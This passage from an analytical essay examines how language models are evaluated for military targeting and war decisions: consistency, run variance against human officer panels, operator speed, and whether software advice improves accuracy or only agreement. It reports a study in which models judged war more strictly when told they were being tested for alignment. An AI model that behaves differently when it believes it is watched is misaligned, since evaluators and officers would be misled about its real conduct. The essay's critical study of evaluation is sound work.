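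GPT-5.2 was far more consistent, launching in at least 93 percent of runs in every scenario and language. An evaluator who measured only consistency would prefer it.

A model's answers can also depend on whether it is told it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values for five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and each model answered every scenario ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

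Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models' answers without the sentence, but civilian victims became the strongest influence for 12 models when the sentence was included. The shift came mainly from success and public support losing influence. The relative weight of civilian victims rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

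If models treat military advantage the same way when they judge a strike, they will look stricter in a test than they are in use. Chupilkin recommends comparing answers to prompts that announce a test with answers to prompts that don't.

The models tested, which include GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, are the newest in any of the tests described here, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since. The models were asked whether to start a war, which the proportionality rule doesn't cover, and no people answered the same question. The number of civilian victims was only "low" or "high", so the results can't show how many deaths a model would accept. The data would allow a dominance test, though, because 16 pairs of scenarios differ only in the number of civilian victims. Such a test would count how often a model was more willing to fight when more civilians would die, which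 average effects can't show.

### Ten runs are not ten officers

Ten runs of one model can't replace a panel of ten officers, because for any given prompt the model has a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers, and each run draws one answer from them. A hundred runs will estimate the model's typical limit, say 16 deaths, more precisely than ten, but they won't add anyone else's opinion.

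Running one model repeatedly with the same prompt is more like asking one officer the same question on a hundred different days than asking a hundred officers. The variation between runs corresponds to occasion noise, and it can't reproduce the lasting differences between people.

Repeated answers from the same model also vary too little to match the variation among people. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions in the role of people with particular characteristics. The variance between runs for the same role was about 12 percent of the variance among real people that those characteristics left unexplained. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated answers from GPT-5.2 showed 72 percent of the variability among people, compared with 38 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 percent for Claude Opus.

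The same shortfall appears in opinion surveys. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that model-generated samples always understated how much people disagree. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) collected 200 answers per case in experiments that varied the details of a short description, much as a researcher would vary the details of a strike. Answers from models trained to follow instructions again varied less than people's, and models without that training gave many unusable answers.

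Increasing the randomness of a model's answers would not fix this. Suppose seven of ten officers approve a strike and three object, and a model with a 70 percent chance of approving it does so in seven of ten runs. A month later, the same three officers will probably object again, and they will probably also be the first to object to a deadlier strike. The model's fourth run has no such connection to its fourth run a month earlier. The counts are the same, but only the officers' answers show a lasting disagreement about how many deaths are acceptable.

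A better method is to ask the model directly what share of officers would approve a strike, then compare its prediction with the share of a real panel that approved. *CogGym* used this method to predict people's answers, partly because repeated runs varied so little. The method still requires a panel of real officers, at least for a sample of the strikes.

### The officer, the screen and the clock

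All these tests examined models on their own, but an officer using a decision-support system sees its output on a screen alongside other information and may have very little time. In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluators should test the model together with its data, interface and operators, the chain of command, and the speed at which they work. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University. They point out that the safety tests AI companies run before selling a model don't cover the law of war. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly when officers must handle thousands of its outputs.

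Their main example is the 2026 US war on Iran, in which language models helped identify and rank targets. By their account, the United States credited AI systems with producing roughly 1,000 targets a day, and its forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days.

That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Shoker and Dorsey think such a pace could overwhelm people's ability to check targets and take precautions. They may be right, but the pace alone doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once. To take invented staff numbers, 50 teams each working 12 hours a day would have had about an hour and three quarters per target, while five teams would have had about ten minutes. Knowing the real numbers would settle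 much of the argument. There is more direct evidence of haste from Gaza, where some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

The death toll can't show whether the software increased or reduced civilian harm either, because that would require knowing which strikes it helped select and what officers would have done without it. Shoker and Dorsey claim only that public evidence of AI reducing civilian casualties is poor and disputed. They want states to show before deployment that people using these systems can still comply with the law.

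### A number is not yet a judgment

Shoker and Dorsey also object that such systems turn assessments that depend on context into predictions and numerical thresholds. They fear this steers commanders towards the machine's choice and narrows their judgment.

A screen might show "12 expected deaths, limit 15, proportionate". The 12 is a forecast, and the 15 is a limit that somebody chose, perhaps for a different kind of target. "Proportionate" here means only that 12 is less than 15, but an officer in a hurry could easily take it for a legal assessment of this particular strike. The Pentagon's old casualty cut-off values carried a similar risk, though they didn't come with a verdict.

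The objection is convincing against the verdict but much weaker against the forecast. A commander has to know roughly how many people a strike may kill, and "some risk to civilians" can mean 2 deaths to one officer and 20 to another. A range would often show the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the screen showed "probably 12, possibly 30", the officer might ask for another look at the building.

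Software can also help before anyone has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre says it built a layer of civilian information for the Maven Smart System, software the US military uses in targeting, alongside its AI assistant. A map that shows a school next to the target might lead a planner to choose a smaller bomb or wait until evening. If that puts fewer people at risk, officers with very different limits on acceptable civilian harm may agree about the strike.

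Shoker and Dorsey are sceptical of these tools and ask why the military wasn't already using them if they protect civilians. But they also argue that there is a legal case for using whatever works, because software that makes an extra precaution feasible can raise the standard attackers have to meet. For example, an army that has a reliable map of schools would find it hard to justify not checking it.

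### Whether advice improves judgment or only agreement

There seems to be no public experiment that shows whether advice from such software makes officers' targeting judgments more accurate or only more alike. Agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy, so researchers might be tempted to report only agreement.

The variance of analysts' forecasts can fall while their error rises. Suppose four analysts forecast 4, 8, 8 and 16 deaths for a past strike that killed 8 people. The software predicts 16, and each analyst moves three quarters of the way towards that figure on a log2 scale. The new forecasts are about 11, 13, 13 and 16. On the same scale, their variance falls from 0.50 to 0.03, so the analysts appear to have become much more reliable. But their mean squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.59, because the software has moved the group's forecasts towards its overestimate.

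An army could test this with past strikes for which it has good casualty counts. It would randomly assign analysts to work with or without the software, and measure both their error and how much they disagree. In some cases it should give the software an outdated population figure and count how many analysts notice. It should also compare analysts who have 20 seconds with analysts who have ten minutes, since analysts in a hurry may miss a mistake they would easily catch with a second look.

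No casualty count could show whether advice helped officers weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, but researchers can measure how far officers follow it. They would give all the officers the same strikes with the same forecasts, and randomly assign each officer to see advice based on a limit of 4 deaths, advice based on a limit of 16, or no advice. If officers approved 30 percent of strikes with 12 expected deaths under the lower limit and 80 percent under the higher one, the choice of software would matter more than most differences between officers. Officers who saw the same advice might also agree with one another more than those who saw none, which a supplier could present as an improvement.
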